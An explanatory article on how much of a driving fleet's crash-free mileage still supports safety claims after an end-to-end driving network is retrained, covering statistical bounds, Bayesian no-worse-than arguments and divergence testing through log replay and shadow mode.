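# How much safety evidence survives when an end-to-end driving network is retrained

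## What crash-free miles show, and why they belong to one software version

An end-to-end driving network is a trained model, or a chain of models trained together, that takes in data from a vehicle's cameras and other sensors and outputs a driving path or direct commands to the steering and brakes. The numbers inside the model, called weights, determine what it does in each situation. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing actions the policy. Developers improve the policy by retraining, which here means any training, continued or from scratch, that changes the weights. They then send the result to vehicles as a release, which is a single software version with a fixed set of weights.

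Much of the evidence that a vehicle driven by an end-to-end network is safe comes from comparing its fleet's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. The miles take years to accumulate, while a release may last only weeks, so by the time the total is large, most of it comes from networks no longer in use. How much of this evidence still supports a claim about the current network depends on what retraining can change and on what crash-free miles prove.

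### Modules and networks

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traditionally built driving software as a pipeline. One subsystem finds the cars, people and lane markings in the sensor data, another predicts where other road users will go, a third plans a path and a fourth steers the vehicle along it. The subsystems pass information to each other in a form that a person can read, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

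Those interfaces let engineers trace the effects of a change. If they replace the pedestrian detector, for example, they can run the old and new detectors on the same recorded drives and mark every moment when the two lists of pedestrians differ. Where the lists agree, the unchanged planner receives the same input and does the same thing. This doesn't guarantee safety, since a planner tuned to the old detector's typical outputs may react badly to a better detector, but the engineers know which moments to check.

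Training an end-to-end network adjusts its weights to reduce an error summed over many driving scenes, and largely the same weights shape the response to all of them. A developer who adds footage of railway crossings to fix a fault there may therefore also change how the car passes a cyclist. Xu and colleagues count catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes what a network learned earlier, among the field's well-known problems. They recommend "version trees" that link each saved set of weights to the data used to train it. Such a record can help explain a lapse once somebody has found it, but it doesn't show which situations to check for lapses.

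In practice the two designs overlap. Early systems such as ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2 were single networks that output control commands directly. Later ones such as UniAD keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages but train them under one objective. The intermediate outputs remain readable, which helps with diagnosis, but a training run can change every stage at once.

The British company Wayve trains one network for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Tesla also replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company once preferred modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human values were hard to write as code.

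Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, rejects the end-to-end label. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model through which the training signal can pass from end to end, but which also produces structured outputs such as objects and road layout. This design is close to a chain of models trained together. Waymo (2026) adds that pure end-to-end designs risk failures that are hard to explain, and that in its own vehicles a separate AI-based validation layer monitors every path the driving model proposes. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made the same case against competitors' single networks in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Thirumalai is talking about rivals, but Elluswamy conceded part of the point in the remark about debugging.

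Releases can follow each other quickly. Version 14.3.7 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software, was the latest on 27 August 2026, when Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reported a driver's account of a car that failed to stop at an active railway crossing. By 24 October, about eight weeks and six version numbers later, Tesla was sending out version 14.3.13, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). Delgado (2026), in *Tesla convierte FSD v15 en algo parecido a GTA 6*, reported that version 15 followed in late November, with changes to the AI that drives the car, and that Elon Musk promised another big release for December. Some of the smaller updates may have left the weights alone, but outsiders can't tell from unchanged release notes.

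### The zero-crash formula

Let λ be the crash rate per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − λ, so the chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − λ)^m, which for small λ is almost exactly exp(−λm). If a fleet has driven m miles without a crash, the usual convention is to reject any crash rate that would give that record less than a 5% chance. Setting exp(−λm) = 0.05 gives λm = ln 20, or about 3. So m crash-free miles support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/m. To support a chosen bound λ, the fleet needs about 3/λ crash-free miles.

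*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that an automated fleet does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, which is harder than putting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 observed deaths. At 50% confidence, which they note the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough to set the upper limit.

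The human benchmark has changed too little since 2013 to matter here. The US traffic death rate per 100 million miles was 1.19 in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. It fell to 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026) and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*).

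### What has to stay the same

The formula uses a single crash rate, λ, for both the miles already driven and the future miles the claim covers. It therefore assumes stationarity, meaning that the rate stays constant across both periods. This requires that neither the driving system nor its operational profile changes. The operational profile is how often each kind of driving situation occurs where and when the vehicle is used.

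Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence failure-free operation can give in software for aircraft, railways and power plants. They used Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate as evidence comes in. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must either see a billion hours without failure or start with a strong belief that the software is reliable. They doubted that anyone could justify a belief that strong.

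Their paper discusses both halves of stationarity. On use, they point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Human crash rates also depend on where people drive. Waymo publishes rates for human drivers on the kinds of street its cars use, and injury crashes range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, its crash rate could multiply even though its software stayed the same.

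Littlewood and Strigini considered a programmer who repairs a fault after a failure. The repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can be. They thought the only way to be highly confident that the repaired program was even as good as before was to run it for a long time and see no failure caused by the repair. The failure-free hours that matter most are therefore those since the last change.

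They did allow an exception for products that evolve in small steps. If a designer replaces one weak part, and tests show that the new part is better, the whole should be better too. But this works only where the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. They also advised designers to separate functions and to keep safety monitors independent of the main control system. The exception applies to some extent to modular driving systems but only weakly to end-to-end networks, because retraining an end-to-end network replaces no identifiable part.

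In many cases, a light retraining probably leaves most behaviour as it was. But deaths are so rare that even a tiny change in behaviour can greatly raise the death rate, so most of the safety evidence may not survive. Suppose a new release drives exactly like the old one except in one mile out of ten million, and in one of every ten such miles the difference kills someone. That adds one death per 100 million miles, which nearly doubles the death rate if the old release matched human drivers.

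In a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Strigini defended the RAND calculation while granting that its assumption of an unchanging system is normally false. Strigini argued that the calculation is worth doing because it describes the best possible conditions. If a safety claim lacks enough support when every mile counts in full, it has even less when some of the miles come from a different system.

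### A fleet that updates every six weeks

A hypothetical fleet that drives 3 million miles a week and receives a new release every six weeks would drive 18 million miles on each release. That weekly mileage is realistic, since Waymo reports more than 4 million. Tesla's robotaxis had driven a little over 10 million miles in total by early December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

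If nobody dies in those 18 million miles, the formula puts an upper bound on the death rate of 3 in 18 million, or about 17 per 100 million miles, which is some 15 times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 82% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance. To reach 275 million miles, the company would have to keep one release unchanged for about 92 weeks or drive it 46 million miles a week. Waymo's driverless total of 271.3 million miles through June 2026 comes close to the required number, but only by adding up years of driving.

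Less severe crashes are more frequent, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rate with that of human drivers. NHTSA's counts for 2024 work out at about 51 injury crashes and 188 police-reported crashes of any kind per 100 million miles. The figure of 77 in Kalra and Paddock counts injured people, not crashes. Waymo's human benchmark for an intermediate category, crashes with a serious injury or worse, is 0.21 per million miles. A real fleet will have some of these crashes, so the last column of the table gives the largest number a release could have in its 18 million miles for its rate to be below the human one with 95% confidence.

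| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Weeks of driving | Expected in one release at the human rate | Most a release can have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 92 | 0.2 | Even zero is too weak |
| Crash with serious injury or worse (Waymo's cities) | 21 | 14 million | 5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Crash with any injury | 51 | 5.9 million | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Any police-reported crash | 188 | 1.6 million | ½ | 34 | 24 |

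When a new release arrives, the fleet loses its evidence at all four severity levels. It can rebuild a case on police-reported crashes within the life of the release if the network is about 30% better than human drivers. For injury crashes, the network has to be more than twice as good. For serious injuries, a single crash is enough to prevent the fleet from making the case. One release never produces enough evidence about deaths, so any claim about them has to draw on earlier releases or on something other than miles.

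The human rates in the table are only roughly comparable with a fleet's. The national figures count each crash once, whereas a fleet counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council lists 55,620 drivers in the 36,297 fatal crashes of 2024, or about 1.7 involvements per 100 million miles. If a release has no fatal crash in 18 million miles, the upper bound on its fatal-crash rate is ten times this human rate, instead of fifteen times the rate in the table. The choice of benchmark matters more for injury crashes. Waymo's is 377 per 100 million miles, seven times the national figure, because it counts vehicles, excludes freeways, is adjusted to the streets where Waymo drives and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Even with these adjustments, a six-week release covers too few miles to show that its fatal-crash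 rate is as low as the human rate.

Minor crashes can't reliably predict how many deaths a driving network will cause, because the ratio between the two depends on the kinds of mistake a driver makes. In 2024 American police recorded about 170 crashes for every fatal one, and if that ratio held for a driving network, a few weeks of minor crashes would be enough to estimate deaths. But Waymo's human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury, while Waymo's own cars have had roughly 60, though that figure is based on a handful of serious crashes. Retraining could change the ratio again. For example, a release that stopped bumping into parked cars but began to misjudge railway crossings would have fewer crashes and more deaths.

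A developer might appeal instead to its track record, arguing that every earlier release turned out well and the same people made this one by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini quantify this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine good releases, about a year's worth at one every six weeks, that chance is 10/11, so the tenth has a one-in-eleven chance of falling short. Even this estimate is generous because it assumes that the nine were good, which 18 million miles each cannot establish for deaths. Later Bayesian methods count old miles in part toward a new version, but they also require some reason to believe that the new version resembles the old. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of that resemblance for software.

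## Bayesian results on carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

Chambers (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, that changing one line of code cancels any claim that a product has proved itself in use. After each overnight update, Chambers wrote, a Tesla owner has "a new vehicle that has not been driven an inch". Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, was more lenient in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017). He argued that each revision is very similar to the one before, so tests of the old one still matter.

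Chambers's rule wastes evidence, because few updates make a car drastically worse. Templeton's view is more plausible but leaves open how much an old mile should count. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, found that the engineering guidelines that accept a record from before a change also don't specify how much weight to give it. Strigini and several colleagues at City, University of London have tried to calculate that weight, and found that it depends heavily on how confident an assessor can be that the change did no harm.

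### A model with two releases

The old release, A, and the new one, B, have unknown probabilities of failure per demand, X_A and X_B. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to work. For a car, this could be a trip, but in most of what follows a demand is a mile and a failure is a fatal crash. A has met n_A demands without a failure, and B has met n_B. The developer wants to show that X_B is no higher than a required bound, p_r. In most examples below, p_r is 10^−8, or one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US traffic death rate.

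Miles driven by the old version, A, are evidence about the new version, B, only if the assessor relates their failure probabilities, X_A and X_B. The assessor can do this with a no-worse-than claim, P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ. If φ is 0.9, the assessor is 90% confident that B is at least as safe as A.

To apply Bayes' theorem in the usual way, the assessor would also need a joint prior, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of values of X_A and X_B. Hardly anyone has evidence that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, then takes the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those statements.

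The method is easiest to see with a single release. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than p_r, and has nothing else to go on. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p_r. A release just above p_r is too dangerous, but only slightly, so it can drive a long way before it fails. After n failure-free miles the guaranteed confidence is

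θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p_r)^n].

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, calculate that 95% confidence requires 75.5 million miles when θ = 0.9, ε = 10^−10 and p_r = 10^−8. The zero-crash formula, which uses no prior belief, requires about 300 million. The difference comes from θ, so the assessor needs good grounds for its value.

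The method is also less cautious than its name suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that its conservatism is relative, because the least favourable prior changes with the claim, the data and the statistical model. The calculation assumes that the assessor's statements are true and that successive demands are independent. But a bank of fog may make the same network fail many times in one morning, and Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered logs that count a safety monitor's failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers. Such logs can lead to dangerously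 optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Why the old system's record makes an optimistic prior

If an assessor uses everything they believe about A's failure probability as the prior for B, then updates it with B's own miles, the result is optimistic even when B is certainly no worse than A. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

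For example, suppose an assessor thinks A is equally likely to fail on one trip in 10 or on one trip in 10,000. B is certainly no worse than A, but the developers have only reduced the higher rate from one in 10 to one in 1,000. B then completes 1,000 trips without a failure. An assessor who takes the shortcut of giving B the same prior as A will rule out one in 10 and conclude that B fails on one trip in 10,000. But a system that fails on one trip in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a failure, so that rate is still possible. B's expected failure probability is about 3.6 in 10,000, more than three times what the shortcut gives.

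In this example, the improvement replaced gross failures, which tests expose quickly, with rare ones, which tests usually miss. The same could easily happen as a driving network matures. A month without failures would then be weaker evidence about a late release than about an early one.

The error grows with the amount of testing. Littlewood and colleagues worked through an example with a smoother prior, with a mean of about one failure in 1,000 demands, for an assessor who is certain that B is no worse. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the guaranteed figure for B is 26 failures per million demands, while the shortcut gives about 9.

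If the assessor is only 90% confident that B is no worse than A, the guaranteed figure also stays above a floor, the tenth percentile of the assessor's belief about A, however many tests B passes. This is because the 10% of doubt may apply to exactly the cases where A is at its best.

### When more good miles lower confidence

Salako and colleagues kept the miles driven by each release separate and used both to calculate the guaranteed confidence in B. They gave each release a 90% chance of meeting the engineering goal of 10^−10, and set φ at 0.95. The table applies their formula to a release B that has not yet driven.

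| Failure-free miles on A | Guaranteed confidence that B meets 10^−8 |
|---|---|
| A few | 89.5% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 30 billion | 46% |
| 100 billion | Below 1% |

Confidence in B rises at first, peaks at about 460 million miles on A, and then falls towards zero, even though every additional mile has been good.

The cause is the 5% of doubt about whether B is as safe as A. The assessor hasn't specified how that doubt is distributed, so the least favourable prior assigns all of it to the case where A is almost perfect and B just misses the bound. Early miles on A mainly rule out both releases being bad, so confidence in B rises. Later miles make it increasingly likely that A is almost perfect, which is the case that holds all the doubt about B.

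Salako and colleagues expected readers to object that no sensible person believes "if A is superb, B must be just inadequate". They replied that the assessor's statements don't rule this out. An assessor who finds the result absurd should look for evidence that supports a stronger statement.

But a milder version of the belief is quite reasonable. Suppose B is a fresh design and φ comes from statistics showing that systems built by B's method are at least as safe as systems built by A's method 95% of the time. If this particular A then builds up an exceptionally good safety record, it was probably an unusually safe product of its method. B is an independent product, so it may well be less safe than A. A network that a developer trains from scratch on a new architecture is in much the same position as B.

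Waymo's total driverless mileage is well short of the peak, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only about a 1% chance of reaching it without a fatal crash. The result matters more as a warning that "probably no worse" is too imprecise a claim to justify applying a large body of evidence from the old version to the new one.

### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, proposed a stronger statement, which they call unconditional improvement. Under it, the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A is φ, whatever A's true failure probability. Evidence that A is safe then never weakens the claim that B is no worse than A, and the guaranteed confidence in B rises steadily with n_A.

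It doesn't rise to certainty. As n_A grows without bound, the evidence removes every possibility except that A meets its engineering goal ε. In the least favourable case A sits exactly at ε. With probability φ, B is there too, and with probability 1 − φ it lies just above p_r. Only B's own miles can separate these two cases, so the guaranteed confidence approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n_B / [φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p_r)^n_B].

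If B has driven no miles, this equals φ. The old version's miles alone, however many there are, can't raise the guaranteed confidence above the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm.

The expression is the single-release formula with φ in place of θ. An endless good record on A therefore lets the assessor start from the belief that the update probably did no harm, instead of the belief that the release probably meets its goal. This helps if φ is higher than θ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues studied that case, reasoning that machine-learning systems often fall short of expectations, whereas an added safety channel rarely does harm. If φ and θ are equal, the old record adds nothing in the limit.

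The odds that B meets the bound start at φ/(1 − φ) and grow by a factor of exp(n_B(p_r − ε)). If φ = 0.9, p_r = 10^−8 and ε = 10^−9, the odds start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes ln(19/9) / (9 × 10^−9), or about 83 million, new failure-free miles. Reaching 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, takes about 266 million.

| φ | New miles for 95% confidence | New miles for 99% confidence |
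|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 327 million | 511 million |
| 0.8 | 173 million | 357 million |
| 0.9 | 83 million | 266 million |
| 0.95 | None | 183 million |
| 0.99 | None | None |

The zeros are correct. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if φ already meets the confidence a regulator demands, experience with A could in theory make operational testing of B unnecessary.

The hypothetical fleet that updates every six weeks would get almost all of its confidence about deaths from φ rather than from new miles. With φ = 0.9, its 18 million miles on one release raise the guaranteed confidence from 90% to about 91%. Reaching 95% would take 28 weeks on the same release.

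*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reaches a similar view of old evidence by a different method. It predicts the chance of operating for a long period without an accident, and includes a prior belief that the design may contain no faults. The old record again helps most while experience with the new system is limited, and how much it helps depends on the strength of the analysis showing that the change did no harm. A prior belief in faultlessness may suit a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be hard to defend for an end-to-end driving network.

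### Does retraining meet the condition?

Unconditional improvement is easiest to justify when the new system, B, fails only in situations where the old system, A, also fails. The standard example, which Salako and colleagues also use, is a protection system to which engineers add an independent safety monitor that can take the safe action by itself. The old system still handles everything it handled before, and the monitor catches some of the situations it missed. The total probability of the situations in which B fails therefore can't exceed the total for A, so X_B ≤ X_A, even if nobody knows which situations those are or how often they occur.

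The argument can fail, because a car's monitor may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision that the network alone would have avoided. But such cases are rare enough in engineering experience for φ to be high, and they don't obviously become more likely when A is very safe.

A retrained network can fail in new situations, so the subset argument doesn't apply. X_B equals X_A minus the probability of the situations that retraining fixed, plus the probability of those in which the network newly fails. B is no worse than A only if the fixed situations are at least as probable as the new failures.

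This makes φ depend on how good A was. Retraining can't remove more failures than A had, but there is no such limit on the failures it can introduce. If A has one fatal crash per 10 million miles, a retraining that removes half of those crashes can introduce quite a few new ones and still make the network safer overall. If A has one per billion miles, a single new fault that causes one fatal crash per 500 million miles outweighs everything the retraining could have fixed. The safer the old network, the harder it is for an update to do no harm overall, so confidence in the no-worse-than claim ought to fall as good miles on A accumulate, which unconditional improvement rules out.

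Salako and colleagues include ordinary bug fixes among the changes for which φ might hold whatever the quality of A, provided that B is identical to A except for the removal of known defects. A developer who retrains a network to stop it ignoring railway signals may describe the update the same way, but retraining also changes the rest of the network.

Popov, also at City, proposed another way to keep old evidence for systems made of parts, which is to combine the record of the unchanged part with a separate record for the new components. After a retraining, the records for the brakes, the sensors and any separate monitor remain usable, but the network's old record does not, because the network is a single component and all of it is new.

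The case against unconditional improvement isn't conclusive. Developers test a candidate before shipping it and reject those that do visibly worse, so new failures aren't random. More data and better training may also lower failure rates nearly everywhere at once, improving even a network that was already good. A developer with evidence of such broad gains could argue for a value of φ that stays valid even when A is excellent. But the evidence would have to cover fatal failures in particular, and a very safe network has too few of those to show a trend.

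A different claim might suit retraining better. The developer could argue that the update adds at most δ to the failure probability, so that X_B ≤ X_A + δ. If A's true failure probability is 10^−9 and the update adds as much as 5 × 10^−9, B's is at most 6 × 10^−9, still below the bound of 10^−8. This claim doesn't become harder to meet as A improves, but it requires the developer to limit how often B fails where A succeeded.

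*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* describes an older method for conventional software, which estimates how far the behaviour of two successive versions differs and corrects the old reliability figure accordingly. Using the old version as a reference leaves fewer runs for people to check by hand. Two driving networks will seldom produce exactly the same path, so engineers would first have to decide which differences matter. By the zero-crash formula, they would then have to compare the networks over 600 million miles without finding a new fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less often than 5 × 10^−9 per mile.

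### Where φ could come from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified a no-worse-than belief, but they thought it might be feasible for some systems. For a bug fix, they suggested 0.5 as a cautious value, because programmers who set out to reduce failures succeed more often than they make things worse. With φ at 0.5, 95% confidence requires 327 million new miles (see the table above), slightly more than the zero-crash formula gives with no prior belief.

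A higher φ needs support from past changes. Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often fixes have reduced reliability in similar circumstances, taking account of the system's complexity and the process for approving changes. Roughly this kind of data exists for ordinary software. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 changes to the Firefox browser, or 12.2% of all changes, introduced new bugs despite code review and regression testing. If a release bundled twenty such changes and each introduced bugs independently, it would have about a 7% chance of containing no new bug. So even in conventional software, the new version's failures are rarely a subset of the old one's. But 12.2% is not an estimate of 1 − φ, because a change that introduces a minor bug while removing a serious one is still an improvement.

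The size of a change matters too. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) covers 101,161 fixes to the Linux kernel and counts the follow-up fixes to each within two years. Its approximate rule for fixes under 200 lines implies about 0.06 follow-ups for a ten-line fix and 0.38 for a hundred-line fix. If the same holds elsewhere, φ should be lower for a large update than for a small one. But there is no agreed measure of the size of a change to a neural network. Brief fine-tuning may alter every weight slightly, so the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much the driving changes.

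A driving company could instead estimate φ from its own history of releases. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes, a φ of 0.95 requires eighteen harmless updates in a row, or about two years of updates at one every six weeks. Deaths are too rare to show that each update was harmless, and even injury crashes are weak evidence. At the human rate, the hypothetical fleet would average about nine injury crashes per release, but it would record thirteen or more in about one release in eight. A real increase of nearly half would therefore often be indistinguishable from chance variation.

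Assessors can also base φ on analysis of the change itself, but such analyses have sometimes been badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments failed. Littlewood and colleagues give an example closer to the question of old evidence. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, a guidance unit, in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new conditions were no more demanding than the old.

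### A chain of releases

So far A has been the release immediately before B. Most of a large fleet's miles were driven on earlier releases, and each update since then adds uncertainty. If an assessor is 95% confident, for each of ten successive updates, that it did no harm, and the updates are independent, the probability that all ten did no harm is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. At one update every six weeks, ten updates take less than fourteen months.

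Independence is a doubtful assumption, since the same people make every update using the same tools. If the updates tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten did no harm could be as high as 0.95. It could be as low as 0.50 if no two updates can both do harm. An assessor who wants a guaranteed minimum and knows nothing about the dependence has to use 0.50. Keeping that minimum at 0.90 over ten updates requires 99% confidence in each.

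These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because one harmful update among ten doesn't necessarily make the tenth release worse than the original. The other nine may have more than made up for it. The assessor could instead compare the latest release with the one that gathered most of the miles, and defend a single φ for that pair. But after ten retrainings the two networks may have little in common, so the assessor can no longer support φ by arguing that an update is only a small change.

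Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their results as a first step towards using experience from several changes. They also point out that developers make some changes to improve performance, without expecting greater safety. For example, if an update makes the car less hesitant at junctions, its developers may consider it an improvement, but that is no reason to raise φ.

### One old scenario for an eighth of a new one

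Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the most recent calculation for road vehicles in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They consider an automated vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and ask how far that record supports its use there in spring and summer. They count scenarios instead of miles. The required failure probability is one in 1,000 per scenario, the engineering goal is one in 10,000, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.9.

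After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 0.844 if the vehicle has no winter record and 0.899 if it has a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The paper estimates that the 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones, so each old scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a new one.

That exchange rate depends on the chosen numbers and on the length of the record. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate. The paper also uses the plain no-worse-than claim instead of unconditional improvement, so a long enough winter record would lower confidence in summer driving. Under the formula from Salako and colleagues, that decline would begin at about 2,200 winter scenarios, beyond the range the paper plots.

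The example gives some support for setting φ to 0.9. Adverse scenarios such as rain and poor visibility make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so it is plausible that summer is no more dangerous, although the paper doesn't derive 0.9 from these percentages. A developer who retrains a network has no equivalent of a weather record to show which situations have become harder for it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao list retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but they keep the software fixed in their calculation and leave software changes to future work.

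## Predicting the new version's crashes from the old version's driving logs

A developer who retrains a driving network still has the old network and recordings of its cars' sensor data and driving decisions. The developer can run the new network on those recordings and count how often its decisions differ from the old one's. Most of the old evidence should still apply if they differ once in a million miles, but very little should if they differ at every junction. The developer can measure this rate, whereas an assessor has to argue for φ, the confidence that an update did no harm.

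### The divergence bound

Imagine that the old network, A, and the new one, B, each drive the same mile in the same traffic. While they choose the same actions, their cars are in the same place and other road users respond to them in the same way, so whatever happens to one car happens to the other. The outcomes can differ only after the first divergence, the moment when the networks first act differently. Every crash that B has is therefore either one that A would have had too or one that follows a divergence. If d is the number of first divergences per mile and c is the chance that B crashes after one, then

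crash rate of B ≤ crash rate of A + d × c.

This gives a value for δ in the claim X_B ≤ X_A + δ. It holds regardless of how the developer retrained the network or how many weights changed.

The bound is conservative because it counts the crashes that B causes but not those it prevents. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) shows how to count both. It simulates each encounter with another aircraft twice, once under the policy being tested and once under a baseline policy, and sorts the results into collisions caused, collisions avoided and encounters where the policy made no difference. A car developer who simulated both networks after each divergence could subtract the crashes B avoids from those it causes. The drone study gives every encounter equal weight, however common it is in real airspace, so its counts do not measure collision rates. To estimate crash rates, a car developer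 would need a sample of divergences that reflects how often each kind occurs on the road.

Suppose an update is allowed to add at most 10^−9 deaths per mile, about a tenth of the human rate. To show with 95% confidence that less than a fraction c of divergences end in a death, we need about 3/c simulated divergences without a death, by the zero-crash formula. The table compares a narrow patch with a full retraining.

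| | Narrow patch | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First divergences (d) | One per million miles | One per 10 miles |
| Highest acceptable chance of a death per divergence (c) | 10^−3 | 10^−8 |
| Simulated divergences needed, with no death | 3,000 | 300 million |
| Miles of logs containing that many divergences | 3 billion | 3 billion |

The human death rate is about 10^−8 per mile, so the fully retrained network passes only if the moments when the two networks disagree are about as safe as any other mile. Showing that takes 300 million simulations, which is also the number of miles a brand-new network would need under the zero-crash formula.

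The last row is a problem for the narrow patch too, because Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would contain only about 270 of the patch's divergences. Engineers could simulate each one eleven times with different speeds and reactions, but the eleven versions would not be independent samples. If the deadly divergences all happened in a kind of place missing from the logs, no number of these variations would reveal them.

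The main advantage of the narrow patch is that people can review its 270 divergences one by one. If nearly all of them occur at railway crossings, engineers can build thousands more crossings in the simulator instead of waiting for the fleet to encounter them. The full retraining would produce 27 million divergences on the same logs, too many for people to review.

### Finding the divergences

The simplest way to find divergences is open-loop log replay. Engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new network, whose outputs don't move the car, and compare those outputs with what the old network did. Replay is exact up to the first divergence, because the new network would have received the same images if it had been driving. Replay therefore measures d well and needs far fewer miles than measuring deaths. Three million miles without a divergence would show, with 95% confidence, that d is below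 one per million miles.

The count depends on which differences engineers decide to ignore. A retrained network diverges almost at once if they ignore none, but the bound is no longer exact if they ignore small ones. For example, a car that brakes more gently by 0.1 metres per second squared, which no passenger would notice, travels 1.25 metres further in five seconds. That extra distance is harmless on an empty road but may be dangerous at a pedestrian crossing.

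Developers can also make the comparison while the car is driving. In shadow mode, the new network runs in the car on its sensor data but has no control, while the old network or a person drives. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, Tesla told California's regulator that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features this way. It said it compared them with Autopilot, its driver assistance system at the time, and with human drivers.

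Shadow mode can cover far more miles than a test fleet without putting anyone at extra risk. But it tests the new network only in situations that the driver in control gets into. Suppose the new network tends to drift five centimetres a second towards the edge of the lane. In shadow mode, the old network keeps the car in the centre, so each comparison shows only a tiny disagreement. If the new network were driving, the car could be half a metre off after ten seconds, in a position that may be rare in its training data. Xu and colleagues describe how such errors compound in networks that learn by imitating human drivers.

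*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes a form of shadow mode in which a virtual car makes its own decisions alongside a real one, which may be driven by an earlier automated system. Once the two cars would be in different places, the objects that the real car's sensors detect no longer fit the virtual car's position. Wang converts the objects' coordinates and limits how long each virtual car runs. This keeps the comparison valid for longer, but it can't show how a cyclist would have reacted if the real car had driven as the virtual one did.

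Shadow mode also tends to make a new network look better than it is. If the old network crashes where the new one would have braked, the developer can credit the new network with avoiding a real crash. But a crash that only the new network would have had appears in the log as a safe mile with a disagreement between the two networks.
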